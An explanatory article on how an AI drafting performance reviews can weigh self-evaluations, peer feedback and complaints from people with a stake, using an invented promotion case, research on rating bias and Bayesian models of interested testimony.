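# How an AI drafting assessments of people should weigh testimony from interested parties

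## How AI drafts assessments from what people write about themselves and others

A performance review is a written assessment of an employee's work over a set period, usually a year. Employers use reviews to set pay, decide promotions and document problems. Reviews are based mostly on what employees write about themselves, what colleagues write about them, and sometimes a complaint. A growing number of managers give this material to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ask it to draft the review.

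Many of the people who supply the material gain or lose by the result. If the model repeats their claims at face value, their interests bias the assessment, but if it drops those claims, the assessment loses most of what anyone knows about the work. A person or the model therefore has to decide how much weight each claim deserves.

### From source material to decision

In a self-evaluation, employees describe their own work, in formats ranging from open essays to short lists. Amazon, for instance, requires its corporate staff to submit three to five concrete accomplishments, such as projects delivered or goals met, according to the *Harvard Business Review* article *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews* (Dellarocas, 2026). Peer feedback comes from colleagues, who answer set questions or write a few paragraphs about the person. A complaint alleges that someone behaved wrongly, for example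 by bullying a colleague or claiming another person's work. The person affected usually writes it, though a witness can too, and it normally goes to a manager or the human resources department. A reviewer may also see it when the alleged conduct bears on the work under review.

Traditionally, the manager reads all this and writes the assessment alone, which is slow. According to research cited by Fortune (2026), managers spend 210 hours a year on performance management, even at companies that hold only one annual review.

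A drafting model is a language model that turns the source material into a draft assessment. The manager pastes in the documents, or a company system fetches them from internal records, and the model also receives instructions about length, criteria and tone. It returns prose, typically an account of strengths and weaknesses with examples. The documents are its only information about the work, so every statement in the draft comes from what someone wrote in them, from the instructions, or from the model's guesses.

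The draft then goes to the decision-maker, who may be a manager, panel or investigator. Benjamin Levick, who leads AI and operations at the corporate card company Ramp, told Carrier Management (2025) that he has AI summarise peer feedback and the work employees submitted during the year, but forms the final opinion himself. He uses AI so that more of the record is considered. He would feel bad if a machine graded him and his manager read out the result, but he would also feel bad if a manager with a few spare hours read 2% of the record and judged him on that.

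Leaving the decision with a person protects the employee less than it seems to, because much of the weighing of evidence happens while the model drafts. A decision-maker who reads only the draft cannot restore a caveat that the model dropped, or notice that praise came from the employee's closest friend. Carrier Management also points to experiments in which people with AI tools often handed over the analysis and relied less on their own judgment. Korn Ferry's *Is AI Mucking Up Performance Reviews?* (2025) opens with an employee who believed she had exceeded all her goals and found that her review barely mentioned it. The consulting firm blames her manager's overreliance on AI.

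### What employers allow

JPMorgan Chase, which has more than 300,000 employees, has the best-documented rule. Its guidelines let supervisors use an internal chatbot to help write reviews but forbid them to use AI tools to assign performance scores or make pay or promotion decisions, Carrier Management reported in November 2025. The guidance also describes AI output as a "starting point" and holds employees responsible for what they submit, according to Finextra's *JPMorgan lets staff use AI to help write performance reviews*, which draws on Financial Times reporting.

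Other large firms have built similar systems. Dellarocas describes Citi's Performance Assist, which drafts evaluations using data from across the bank, and an internal assistant at Boston Consulting Group that reportedly cuts the time spent writing reviews by 40%. Talent Signal, from the payroll platform Rippling, goes further than any of these. It examines new employees' first 90 days of output and labels each person "high potential," "typical" or "pay attention." The manager can respond with a thumbs up or down.

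JPMorgan's rule does not let AI set the score, and Dellarocas likewise argues that AI should never generate ratings. This limit is sensible, but the text that AI may still draft can influence the score a good deal. A paragraph that calls someone the leader of a project suggests a different score from one that calls the same person a contributor, whoever enters the number. Dellarocas worries mainly about the effect of such drafting. He argues that managers still work from partial observation and subjective impressions, and that AI makes all of their narratives sound equally convincing, so poor information becomes harder to detect.

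The people who supply the source material also use these tools. The software company HubSpot surveyed about 300 marketers, including managers and ordinary staff, and published the results in its *Performance Review Playbook (+ AI Toolkit)*. In the survey, 35% said they had used AI in their review process, and 35% said they paste in a draft and ask AI to make it stronger or more specific. A drafting model may therefore receive a self-evaluation that another model has already sharpened.

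### How common the practice is

Survey figures range widely, partly because their questions differ, and most come from companies that sell something to employers or jobseekers. The most useful figure from 2026 comes from Headway, because it asked 1,000 managers directly about using AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reported in October 2026 that 33% had done so. Who paid for the survey is unconfirmed.

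TechRadar compares the 33% with 41% in a similar survey a year earlier, but the difference is not good evidence of a decline, because the two surveys appear to come from different companies using different samples. The 41% seems to be from ZeroBounce's survey of 1,000 US professionals, which featured in Tech Edition's *Managers increasingly turn to AI for performance reviews* (2025).

Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports much higher numbers, from a survey of 1,342 US managers that the company commissioned from the polling platform Pollfish in June 2025. Of those who use AI to manage people, 91% said they assess performance with it and 77% said they use it to determine promotions. More than a fifth said they often or always let it make decisions without human input. These percentages exclude managers who do not use AI to manage people,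 and the questions were broad. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) pointed out that the data do not distinguish a manager who organises notes for a review from one who asks ChatGPT whom to lay off.

Official adoption by companies looks lower. Consulting Magazine's *Companies see big productivity gains in fixing performance reviews* (2025) reports that the advisory firm WTW found in 2025 that 37% of companies used AI somewhere in performance management, and that 37% of deployments covered performance reviews. Multiplying the two suggests that roughly 14% of companies, or one in seven, used AI for reviews. The gap between that and one manager in three could reflect a year's growth, but some of it is probably managers using AI on their own initiative. The Predictive Index, which sells talent-assessment tools, surveyed 399 managers in 2026 about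 preparing for difficult conversations, and CIO Dive reported that 44% had entered employees' names and performance details into public AI tools. Only 45% of the organisations in that survey had a formal written policy on AI in performance management.

There is less evidence on the use of AI for complaints. SHRM, the professional association for human resources staff, surveyed its own research panel in December 2025 and found AI in 39% of HR functions. (Its report gives the number of respondents as both 1,908 and 1,722.) Labour and employee relations, which usually deals with grievances, was among the areas where organisations had adopted AI least.

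### An invented case: Dana's promotion

In this fictional case, Dana works at a software company and seeks promotion to team lead. The main item in her favour is the migration of the company's billing system from old software to new. A drafting model will prepare the assessment from five documents, and a promotion panel will decide.

| Source | Position | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, self-evaluation | Candidate for the post | She led the migration. |
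| Omar, peer feedback | Rival for the same post | The migration ran late, and Dana was hard to reach when things broke. |
| Lena, peer feedback | Dana's friend | Dana held the project together. |
| Priya, complaint | Colleague whom Dana recently rated poorly | Dana took credit for Priya's work. |
| Project log | Automatic record of tasks and code changes | Dana opened the project and assigned its tasks. Priya submitted most of the code changes in the final weeks. The log holds nothing about who designed the plan or who settled disputes. |

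The table doesn't show that anyone is lying. Dana could have organised a late project, been unreachable on a bad day, and described the result without acknowledging Priya's part in it. Much depends on the word "led", which can mean planning the work, directing people or doing the hardest part of it.

Testimony is any statement by a person offered as evidence about their own or someone else's conduct or work. All four people in the case give testimony. The log's automatic entries are a different kind of evidence, but a progress note Dana typed into the log would count as testimony.

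An interested party is someone who gains or loses by what the assessment says. Dana and Omar want the same job, Lena has a friendship to protect, and Priya may want her own rating reconsidered or may simply resent it. Calling them interested parties doesn't accuse them of anything, since Priya would have a stake in her complaint even if every word of it were accurate.

Advocacy means selecting, framing or wording material to bring about a result, whether or not any of it is false. A self-evaluation in a promotion round is advocacy almost by design, since the company has invited Dana to make her case. The discount is how much less a statement changes belief because its author has a stake. Suppose Lena's praise would have impressed the panel a good deal if it came from a colleague with no tie to Dana, but impresses them only slightly once they learn the two are friends. The discount is the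 difference between those two effects. A discounted statement is still some evidence, and a small stake may call for hardly any discount.

### Lies, omissions and honest self-flattery

A stake can distort testimony even when the person giving it is honest. Dana would be lying if she wrote that she led the migration while believing that Priya had led it. But she could also give the panel a false picture using only statements that match the log, by listing the tasks she assigned and the date the new system went live and leaving out who wrote the code. Or she could sincerely believe that the project was hers, because she remembers her own late evenings and saw little of Priya's, and because people tend to rate their own work highly.

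These histories call for different checks. Comparing Dana's claims with the log can expose a lie about a recorded fact, but it reveals an omission only if someone also looks for what the log contains and her self-evaluation leaves out. Asking whether she seems sincere does not help with self-flattery, because in that case she believes what she wrote. A model drafting from text alone will seldom be able to tell which history produced the sentence, and it does not need to. It can discount the claim because Dana has a stake in it, which the panel can often confirm, without judging what she believed or intended, which the panel usually cannot determine. The draft also avoids hinting that a colleague is a liar merely because she wants a promotion.

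People appear to leave things out of their self-reviews often, and not always to make themselves look good. People Matters reported a survey (sponsor unconfirmed) that asked employees what they deliberately omit. Thirty-six per cent avoided feedback about management, 23% hid their real career goals and 18% hid struggles or requests for support. Hiding struggles or requests for support makes the employee look better, but withholding feedback about a manager is more likely to be self-protection, and it shields the manager.

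### Why interested parties have to stay in

The simplest remedy, ignoring everyone with a stake, would usually exclude the people who saw the work firsthand. In Dana's case, it would remove all four people and leave only the log, which doesn't cover what the panel wants to know. People learn how a colleague works by sharing projects with them, competing with them, reporting to them or becoming their friend, and each of those relationships creates a stake. Managers have a stake too, since a team's results reflect on whoever runs it. Applying the rule to complaints would be even worse, because it would mean ignoring everyone who reports a harm done to themselves.

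Companies bar interested people from some roles. Omar, for example, should not sit on the panel that chooses between him and Dana, and the company can easily find someone else to take the seat. But nobody else can replace his account of what he saw during the migration, which is a reason to read his feedback even though he has no part in the decision.

Relying on records alone would also tilt the result towards work that leaves traces. Dellarocas notes that when organisations try to make evaluations more objective, they rely on outputs and metrics, and so miss contributions such as mentoring a colleague or resolving a conflict. He proposes that AI search for original documents that show good judgment, such as a memo that corrected a flawed assumption, and link each one so that managers can check it. This would considerably reduce the dependence on testimony. But to guard against surveillance,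 Dellarocas also wants employees to see the material first and choose which pieces enter their review. The person with the most at stake would then select the evidence. Dana could submit the page on which she assigned the tasks and leave out the weeks of code changes under Priya's name.

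## Finding out who has a stake and which way it pulls

If Dana picks the records that the panel sees, the panel needs to know that she picked them and that she wants the post. It needs similar background on everyone else in the file. Before a drafting model summarises the material, the manager or a human resources officer should write down what each author gains or loses by the result, which way that pulls their testimony, what they could have seen first-hand, and whether the stake is on record or only a guess. It's best to do this before reading the testimony closely, because a reader who already dislikes an account can easily think of a motive that fits.

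For the promotion case, the table looks like this.

| Author | Gain or loss | Pull on Dana's assessment | Could have seen at first hand | Basis for the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Gets the post if the panel is impressed | Up | Her own planning, the tasks she assigned, disputes she dealt with | On record: her application |
| Omar | Has a better chance of the post if Dana looks weak, but may report to her if she wins | Down, with some reason for caution | Missed dates, his own attempts to reach Dana | On record: his application |
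| Lena | Protects a friendship | Up | Unclear, since she gives no examples | Guess: colleagues call them friends |
| Priya | Gets credit for the code if the panel believes her, and perhaps a second look at her own rating | Down | Her own code changes, her dealings with Dana | Her poor rating is on record; resentment is a guess |

Any notes Dana typed into the project log belong in her row, and the manager who assembles the file should have a row too.

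It matters which way a stake pulls, because a stake is a reason to doubt only the testimony that serves it. Omar's rivalry with Dana is a reason for caution about his remark that she was hard to reach, but it would be no reason to doubt him if he had praised her planning.

An author's stake is separate from what the author could have seen. Lena's praise would be weak evidence if she worked in another department and had only heard about the migration, whether or not she was Dana's friend. The last column keeps guesses from being treated as facts, because nothing in the sentence "Priya resents Dana" would show a drafting model that a manager had guessed it.

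### How people rate their own work

Employees' ratings of their own performance agree only weakly with their supervisors' ratings. In *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009), Heidemeier and Moser pooled 115 samples, with 37,752 people in total, and found a correlation of .22 between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that employees and supervisors agreed perfectly about who performed better than whom, and 0 would mean that their ratings were unrelated. Statistical correction raised the figure to .34, which is still low.

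The other problem is inflation. In Western samples, self-ratings averaged 0.32 of a standard deviation above supervisors' ratings. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) That difference is real but modest. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal spread and have a correlation of 0.22, the gap between an employee's own rating and the supervisor's has an average of 0.32 and a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.22)), or about 1.25. Roughly 60% of employees would then rate themselves above their supervisor's rating and 40% below it. Some of the 40% is noise, but a rule that treats every self-evaluation as inflated would still be wrong about many people.

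Supervisors can be wrong too. They see only part of the work and have stakes of their own, so a disagreement between them and the person they supervise doesn't show who is mistaken. Comparisons with other measures give similar results, though. The 2014 synthesis *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* combined 22 meta-analyses comparing self-evaluations with test scores, grades and supervisors' evaluations. The average correlation was .29, with individual results ranging from .09 to .63. Agreement was stronger when people judged themselves in a specific area, and when the task was objective, familiar or simple.

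For Dana's panel, this favours narrow claims over broad ones. Dana is less likely to be honestly mistaken about "I wrote the plan and assigned the tasks" than about "I led the migration", which is a broad judgment about a complex job. The panel can also check the task assignments against the log.

How an employer words the question may also help. *Self-evaluations in adult education and training* reports that Mabe and West, who published an early meta-analysis of self-evaluations in 1982, advised against asking people whether they are "average" or "above average" in the abstract. They preferred instructions that stress comparison with other people. Comparison gives everyone the same reference point, but people can still choose different adjectives, and an experiment on self-promotion shows how much those can differ.

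### Equal work, different descriptions

Exley and Kessler (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion*, gave online participants a 20-question test of maths and science. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that they had performed well. They knew that another participant, acting as an employer, might see only one of their self-evaluations before deciding whether to hire them and at what wage. The average rating was 53. Women's ratings were about 13 points lower than those of men with the same test score.

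Part of the gap came from what people believed about their results. When Exley and Kessler told participants their exact score and how it compared with 100 others', the gap fell to 7 points. Even when another version also told them the average answer given by others with the same score, women still rated themselves 12 points lower.

Strategic boasting did not explain the gap between men and women either. In a version with no employer to impress and a fixed payment, both described themselves less favourably, by nearly the same amount, and the gap was as large as before.

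The employers did not allow for any of this. They were 9 to 12 percentage points less likely to hire a woman than a man with the same score, depending on which answer they saw. Exley and Kessler also showed other participants the average answers of men and women and paid them to predict the two groups' scores. These participants predicted that the men had done better, though the two groups had performed about equally.

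The gap disappeared when people took a verbal test instead, and it was small or absent when they evaluated somebody else's maths and science score. The tasks were also short and online, with small payments, whereas a self-evaluation at work covers months and is written for a manager who knows the employee. But the experiment holds performance constant, which is rarely possible with workplace data, and shows that the descriptions still differ.

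### Why one fixed discount is unfair

A company that notices inflated self-evaluations might tell its drafting model to mark all of them down by the same amount. Suppose two employees each do work that deserves 50 out of 100 (the numbers are illustrative). One rates their own work at 60 and the other at 47, which reproduces the 13-point gap. Taking 10 points off each corrects the confident employee's rating to 50 but lowers the modest one's to 37. Cutting both by a sixth instead gives 50 and 39, which still leaves the modest employee's rating much too low.

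Adding points for women would not fix this. The 13 points are an average from one kind of task, so the adjustment would reward confident women without helping modest men.

A better approach is to discount everyone's adjectives heavily and give more weight to statements about particular actions. Exley and Kessler's results offer some support for this. In the private versions of their study, men and women who performed equally well claimed similar amounts when asked how many cents they deserved for their work. The researchers suggest that the gender gap in self-promotion may be specific to subjective descriptions. If Dana calls her planning "exceptional" and a quieter colleague calls similar planning "fine", a drafting model can leave out both words and report what each of them planned.

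Discounting still can't correct for modest people who don't mention an achievement at all. The manager can reduce this problem by asking every employee the same specific questions, such as which decisions they made and what changed as a result. Some people will still give longer answers than others, which doesn't prove they did more work.

### Rivals, friends and the purpose of a rating

A colleague's stake can pull toward either leniency or harshness. Research on ratings has found both in different settings, and the difference seems to depend largely on what the rater stands to gain.

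The purpose of a rating can influence how high it is. In *Where all the Children are Above Average*, Jawahar and Williams (1998) pooled 22 studies that compared ratings used for decisions such as pay and promotion with ratings used for research or employee development. The ratings for decisions were about a third of a standard deviation higher. The difference was larger in real organisations (0.41) than in laboratories (0.09), and larger when managers rated subordinates (0.40) than when subordinates rated managers (0.09). Jawahar and Williams describe possible motives for giving higher ratings, including avoiding an unpleasant conversation, winning a subordinate a pay rise and encouraging a poor performer.

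Those averages are a rough guide at best. Results varied so much between studies that the effect is probably reversed in some settings, and Jawahar and Williams give no separate figure for peers. Their analysis is more useful for weighing testimony from Dana's manager than from Omar, because a manager gains little by marking a subordinate down, while Omar is competing with Dana.

Experiments with a prize at stake come closer to Omar's position. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, had 160 students work in groups of eight for half an hour, preparing letters and hand-addressing the envelopes. Each student then counted the others' envelopes and rated their quality. The researchers also hired a US Postal Service letter carrier as a neutral judge of the same envelopes. When the best producer won a $25 bonus and the students' own ratings helped decide the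 winner, students credited each rival with about 7.6 envelopes after adjusting for quality, compared with the letter carrier's 9.6. When pay depended only on each person's own output, students were slightly generous to each other, though that difference could have been chance.

Students systematically undercounted people who had produced more than they had, so the strongest competitors were undercounted the most. If Omar behaves the same way, his criticism would be harshest when Dana is a serious candidate, so the panel should not read harsh criticism from him as a sign that she is a weak one.

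A student who stands to gain $25 may not behave like a worker earning a wage. *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics* (Dugar and Kamei, 2025) therefore uses a field experiment with experienced vegetable packers in West Bengal, India. In groups of three, the packers filled baskets with tomatoes, then counted the tomatoes in each other's baskets and rated the packing. An expert with 14 years in the trade judged the same baskets without the workers' knowledge. The researchers kept each group's total prize money constant and changed only how much more the winner received than the other two.

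Ninety workers packed under both the smallest prize gap (200 rupees) and the largest (800 rupees), in an area where a day's wage was roughly 400 to 600 rupees. Peers rated quality about 6 points out of 100 below the expert's rating under the small gap and about 20 points below it under the large one. Their counts changed much less. Out of around 100 tomatoes, they reported about one too few under the small gap and four too few under the large one. Peer ratings changed the order of finish in roughly 30% to 40% of groups.

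Some of the shortfall could be honest disagreement about what good packing looks like. But that would not explain why the shortfall more than tripled when the prize gap grew, since the same people were rating the same kind of work. *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a laboratory experiment, also found more sabotage when the gap between wages was wider. The table should therefore record the size of a stake as well as its direction. A promotion with a large rise gives Omar more reason to slant his account than a change of title alone would.

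The packers' ratings also show that bias is more likely in judgments of quality than in counts, because a miscount is easy to expose and a low mark for quality is a matter of opinion. Omar's claim that the migration ran late resembles a count, because the panel can compare the planned and actual dates. "Hard to reach" is closer to a quality rating, so it needs more caution unless Omar can point to particular messages or calls.

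Friends have the opposite incentive, which is to give favourable testimony. In *You Rate Me and I'll Rate You*, Artz, Deller and Leonelli (2025) studied an online retailer where employees rate one another and the ratings affect pay and careers. Pairs who rated each other in the same round gave higher ratings on average than people whose ratings went in only one direction. The gap was larger when the pair could expect to rate each other again, and when both had strong incentives to cooperate for pay and promotion. Artz and colleagues conclude that strategic rating explains at least part of the gap under those conditions. Some of it could also reflect people choosing to work with good colleagues, since the study had no independent measure of performance.

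The retailer's supervisors were less likely to veto a proposed rater when the pair would rate each other, and they gave mutual ratings more weight when they had few ratings to go on. This may have been reasonable, because people who work closely together see more of each other's work. Lena's closeness to Dana may likewise give her both better information and a reason to be kind, and a drafting model should not infer from the friendship alone which matters more.

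### Stakes that the text does not show

Omar can give feedback without mentioning that he has applied for the same post. Lena can write about Dana as any satisfied colleague would, and neither of them has to mention that a pay decision is coming. A drafting model that receives only what they wrote has to guess what stake each person has or ignore the question.

The organisation already holds some of the missing information. Artz and colleagues, for example, could identify mutual raters from the retailer's system, which recorded whom employees nominated, which nominations supervisors vetoed and which requests raters declined. Other facts are in recruitment files, or are known to people but not written down.

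| Stake | Who could supply it | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| The round affects pay or promotion | Human resources | Low: usually common knowledge |
| Two authors rate each other | The feedback system | Low for a yes or no, higher if it includes the ratings |
| Two people have applied for one post | The recruitment system | Moderate: reveals a private application |
| The subject recently rated the author poorly | The personnel file | High: puts one employee's rating in another's review |
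| Friendship, romance or a grudge | Only the people concerned | High: concerns private life, and others can only guess |

Each fact can help in weighing testimony, but it also exposes someone who is not the subject of the review. If the draft identifies Omar as a rival applicant, Dana may learn about an application he wanted to keep quiet. If it mentions Priya's rating, everyone on the panel learns of it, and perhaps others do too. Dana has a fair interest in knowing that a competitor criticised her, and the organisation has to decide before the review starts how to balance that against Omar's privacy. Otherwise, the outcome will depend on how the drafting model happens to word a paragraph.

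It can limit the damage by supplying each person's stake without explaining how it arose. For Priya, "has a recent documented conflict of interest with the subject" would be enough, with no score. The decision-maker can keep the table and leave it out of the text the employee receives. Where the model runs also matters, because many managers already paste employees' details into public AI tools, and a list of colleagues' rivalries and grudges would be worse to put there.

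The least intrusive way to find out about friendships is to ask. A feedback form can include a question about whether the author has a personal relationship with the subject, or stands to gain or lose by the result. Some people will not answer truthfully, and a blank answer doesn't prove there is no stake. The question may still help by making authors think about their position. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, people did less damage to their rivals when the experimenters openly called it "sabotage". It is uncertain whether a question on a feedback form would have a similar effect.

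The alternative, searching messages, calendars or personal data for relationships, is hard to justify. Artz and colleagues found that employees were more likely to nominate raters who resembled them demographically. A system could use that pattern to predict who is friends with whom, but it would be treating shared age or sex as evidence of bias. It would then discount Lena's praise because she resembles Dana, even if the two had barely spoken.

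### Why tone is a poor guide to motive

An AI can't reliably infer a hidden stake from the tone of testimony. Warm praise could come from friendship, blunt criticism from rivalry and an angry complaint from a desire for revenge, but each tone has too many other possible causes.

Exley and Kessler found that incentives made people describe themselves more favourably, so a stake can change tone. But the differences between men and women remained when nobody had anything to gain, so a reader with a single self-evaluation cannot tell whether its confidence comes from ambition or habit. If Dana writes boldly, she may write that way about everything.

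Harshness is no easier to interpret. In one version of the envelope experiment, the students competed for the bonus but knew that only the experimenter's ratings would decide the winner. They still marked each other down by almost one envelope on average. The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that competition alone may provoke it, without any plan to profit. Omar could be unfair to Dana in the same way and sincerely believe he was objective. Priya's anger would be equally natural whether she was inventing a grievance or had watched someone else take credit for weeks of her work.

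The tone of a self-evaluation may not be the author's own. Some employees have AI sharpen their drafts, so one that sounds like a sales pitch may have started as three hesitant sentences.

Whoever instructs a drafting model should therefore tell it to take stakes only from the table and to leave motives out of the draft. If the table doesn't list Lena's friendship, the model should not add it just because she used the word "wonderful". It can note that she gives no examples, which is true whatever her reasons, and the manager can ask her for one.

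## Calculating how far to discount an interested claim

The stakes table tells a manager whose testimony needs caution and in which direction, but not how much. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, can put a rough figure on it. The reader estimates how probable it was that this author would make the statement if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and the rule is then:

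odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 (even odds), and a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3.

Suppose the panel starts at even odds on Dana's claim that she led the migration. (All the probabilities for her case are illustrative.) If she did lead it, she would say so with probability 0.9. If she didn't, she might still say so with probability 0.6, because she wants the post and may sincerely remember it that way. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1 and the panel's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A colleague with no stake might say the same thing with probability 0.9 if it were true and only 0.1 if it were false. That ratio is 9, so belief would rise to 0.9. Because of Dana's stake, her claim raises the panel's belief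 by 0.3 less than the colleague's would.

Only the second probability differs between the two authors. A stake in the claim makes a statement weaker evidence because the statement is then likely even when the claim is false. The 0.6 includes both lying and honest self-flattery.

The discount also has a limit. As long as Dana is more likely to claim leadership when she led than when she didn't, the ratio stays above 1 and her claim still counts slightly in her favour. At a ratio of exactly 1, the claim provides no evidence either way, which is roughly the case when every candidate in a promotion round writes "strong communicator".

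| Statement | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana says she led the migration | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| A colleague with no stake says Dana led it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Dana admits she was unreachable during an outage | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.97 |
| Dana does not claim to have led the migration | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

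### Admissions and silences

The third row is a statement against interest, meaning one that would hurt its author if the reader believed it. Most people who were unreachable during an outage would leave that out of a self-evaluation, so the probability that Dana mentions it is only 0.3 even if it happened. But she would almost never invent it, so the ratio is 30 and belief rises to about 0.97. The rarity of such admissions doesn't matter, because the update depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities.

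Game theorists rely on a similar intuition. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, Wolitzky (2024) notes that a speaker known to want a high rating can credibly "confess" to deserving the lowest one.

Some admissions, though, do no harm to the person making them. A candidate who writes "I take on too much" loses nothing and looks candid. If Dana would make a harmless admission with probability 0.15 when it was false, the ratio would drop from 30 to 2 and belief would reach only 0.67. Whether a statement goes against someone's interest depends on their whole situation. Praising Dana goes against Omar's interest as her rival, but it could also help him, since he may report to her next year. Even a real admission supports only the thing admitted. Dana's honesty about the outage is weak evidence about who designed the migration plan.

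The last row applies the first row's estimates to Dana's silence. If she would claim leadership with probability 0.9 when it was true and 0.6 when it was false, she would stay silent with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. Her silence would lower the panel's belief from 0.5 to 0.2, while a claim would raise it only to 0.6. So when an author is eager to impress, a missing claim is stronger evidence than a claim.

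Economist Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) builds this reasoning into a model of selling, in which buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. A seller with the best product shows the evidence, so buyers infer that a silent seller's product is not the best. The best of the remaining sellers then gains by showing evidence too, and so on, until only the seller with the worst product has any reason to stay silent.

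An omission from a self-evaluation is usually weaker evidence. A form that asks for three to five accomplishments forces people to omit true ones, and modest people omit them anyway. Suppose a modest employee would claim leadership with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. Starting from a probability of 0.5 that it is true, the absence of a claim lowers that probability only to 0.36, while a claim raises it to 0.83. The panel usually can't tell a modest author from an eager one, which is another reason to ask every candidate the same direct questions. Failing to answer a direct question is stronger evidence than omitting something nobody asked for.

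### A model of where the probabilities come from

The 0.6 for Dana was a guess. In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, Oktar and colleagues offer a way to derive such numbers from what a speaker wants. They model motivational vigilance, which means adjusting belief in a statement for the speaker's intentions and incentives.

The model has a speaker who recommends something and a listener who decides what to do. It begins with what the speaker cares about:

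J(a) = λRₗ(a) + (1 − λ)Rₛ(a)

Here *a* is an action the listener might take, such as promoting Dana. Rₗ(a) is the listener's reward from that action and Rₛ(a) is the speaker's. The speaker's benevolence, λ (lambda), ranges from 0 for someone who cares only about themselves to 1 for someone who cares only about the listener. The speaker tries to increase J(a), a blend of the two rewards.

The second step gives the probability that the speaker chooses a particular statement, *u*:

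P(u) ∝ exp[β × Σₐ J(a) × π(a | u)]

The term π(a | u) is the probability that a trusting listener, who takes words at face value, takes action *a* after hearing *u*. The sign Σₐ means adding up over all possible actions, so the sum is the blended reward the speaker can expect from saying *u*. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the speaker picks the most rewarding statement, and when it is zero the choice is random. "Exp" is the exponential function, which turns any score into a positive number. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results for all possible statements must be scaled to add up to 1.

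Finally, a vigilant listener reasons backwards from the words:

P(Rₗ | u) ∝ P(u | Rₛ, Rₗ, λ) × P(Rₛ) × P(Rₗ) × P(λ)

This is Bayes' rule again. The first term on the right comes from the second step and is how likely this speaker was to say *u* given particular rewards and a particular benevolence. The other three terms are what the listener believed beforehand about the speaker's reward, the listener's own reward and the speaker's benevolence. If the listener is unsure about the speaker's reward or benevolence, they work through each possibility and add up the results.

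Suppose Lena can recommend for or against promoting Dana, and a trusting panel would do whatever she said. Promoting Dana is worth +1 to the panel if she would be a good team lead and −1 if she would be a bad one. Not promoting her is worth 0 to everyone. Let β be 4 and the starting odds be even. If Lena has no stake and λ is 0.5, she recommends Dana with probability 0.88 when Dana would be good and 0.12 when she would be bad, so her recommendation raises the panel's belief that Dana would be good to 0.88. If Dana is Lena's friend and Lena gains 1 from the promotion, the probabilities become 0.98 and 0.50, and the belief rises only to 0.66. But if λ is 0.9, because Lena cares much more about the team than about the favour, the same stake lowers the panel's belief after her recommendation only from 0.97 to 0.96. A large incentive therefore calls for a large discount only when the speaker would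 act on it.

Oktar and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In the first experiment, 626 US adults read about someone recommending a credit card, a house or a medical treatment. In the credit card version, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Larger bonuses made participants doubt the card more, but the effect was weaker when they thought the adviser cared about them. Across the 16 combinations, the model's predictions correlated with the average answers at .94 to .99.

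A crude rule, benevolence minus incentive, predicted the answers in the first experiment about as well as the full calculation, so that experiment doesn't prove people were doing the full calculation. The second experiment, with 555 people, tested the two explanations against each other by giving adviser and listener a shared reward. The credit card company, for instance, now split the bonus equally between them. Larger bonuses then increased trust, as the full model predicts, and the crude rule predicted the answers poorly. The researchers had excluded 83 people who did not understand that the rewards were shared, so the result describes people who understood the incentives.

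To handle shared rewards, the model adds a number ρ (rho) for how closely the two parties' rewards align, from −1 (exact opposites) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When ρ is zero or more and an action gives the speaker a reward of x, between 0 and 1, the probability that the action is good for the listener is (1 − ρ) × 0.5 + ρx. If ρ is 0.6 and the speaker gains the full amount, that probability is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 before the speaker says anything. Dana's manager might be in this position if the manager's bonus depends on how well the new team lead performs. The table entry "gains from the promotion" would then be a reason to trust the manager's recommendation, so the table should record how the author gains as well as how much.

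*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later used the model as a benchmark for AI systems. For a real promotion panel, the model is more useful for choosing what to ask than for calculating a discount, because nobody can measure Lena's λ. The model also describes a speaker who knows the truth and chooses words for their effect, which fits advocacy well but not self-flattery, where the author has misjudged the work.

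### What an interested reader can credibly be told

Economists have studied interested testimony for decades, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two assumptions they have mostly used. In some models, people can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. In others, they can say anything without penalty. A performance review can contain both kinds of testimony. The project log is close to the first kind, and a statement like "Dana held the project together" is the second.

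In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed what a well-informed sender tells a receiver with different interests when lying carries no direct penalty. They found that the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth falls. Communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

Wolitzky's slides give a formula for a simple case, which can be applied to a rating from 0 to 100. Assume every level of performance is equally likely and that Dana wants a rating 10 points above the one she deserves. If the panel believed exact scores, she would add 10 to hers, so it can't believe them. It can believe a choice between two vague messages, "below 30" and "above 30", and its best response is to give a 15 for the first and a 65 for the second. If Dana deserves 30, she wants a 40, which is 25 points from either rating, so she has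 no reason to prefer one message. If she deserves less, she prefers the lower rating, and if she deserves more, she prefers the higher one. Three messages would be credible if she wanted only 5 extra points, and none would be if she wanted 25 or more.

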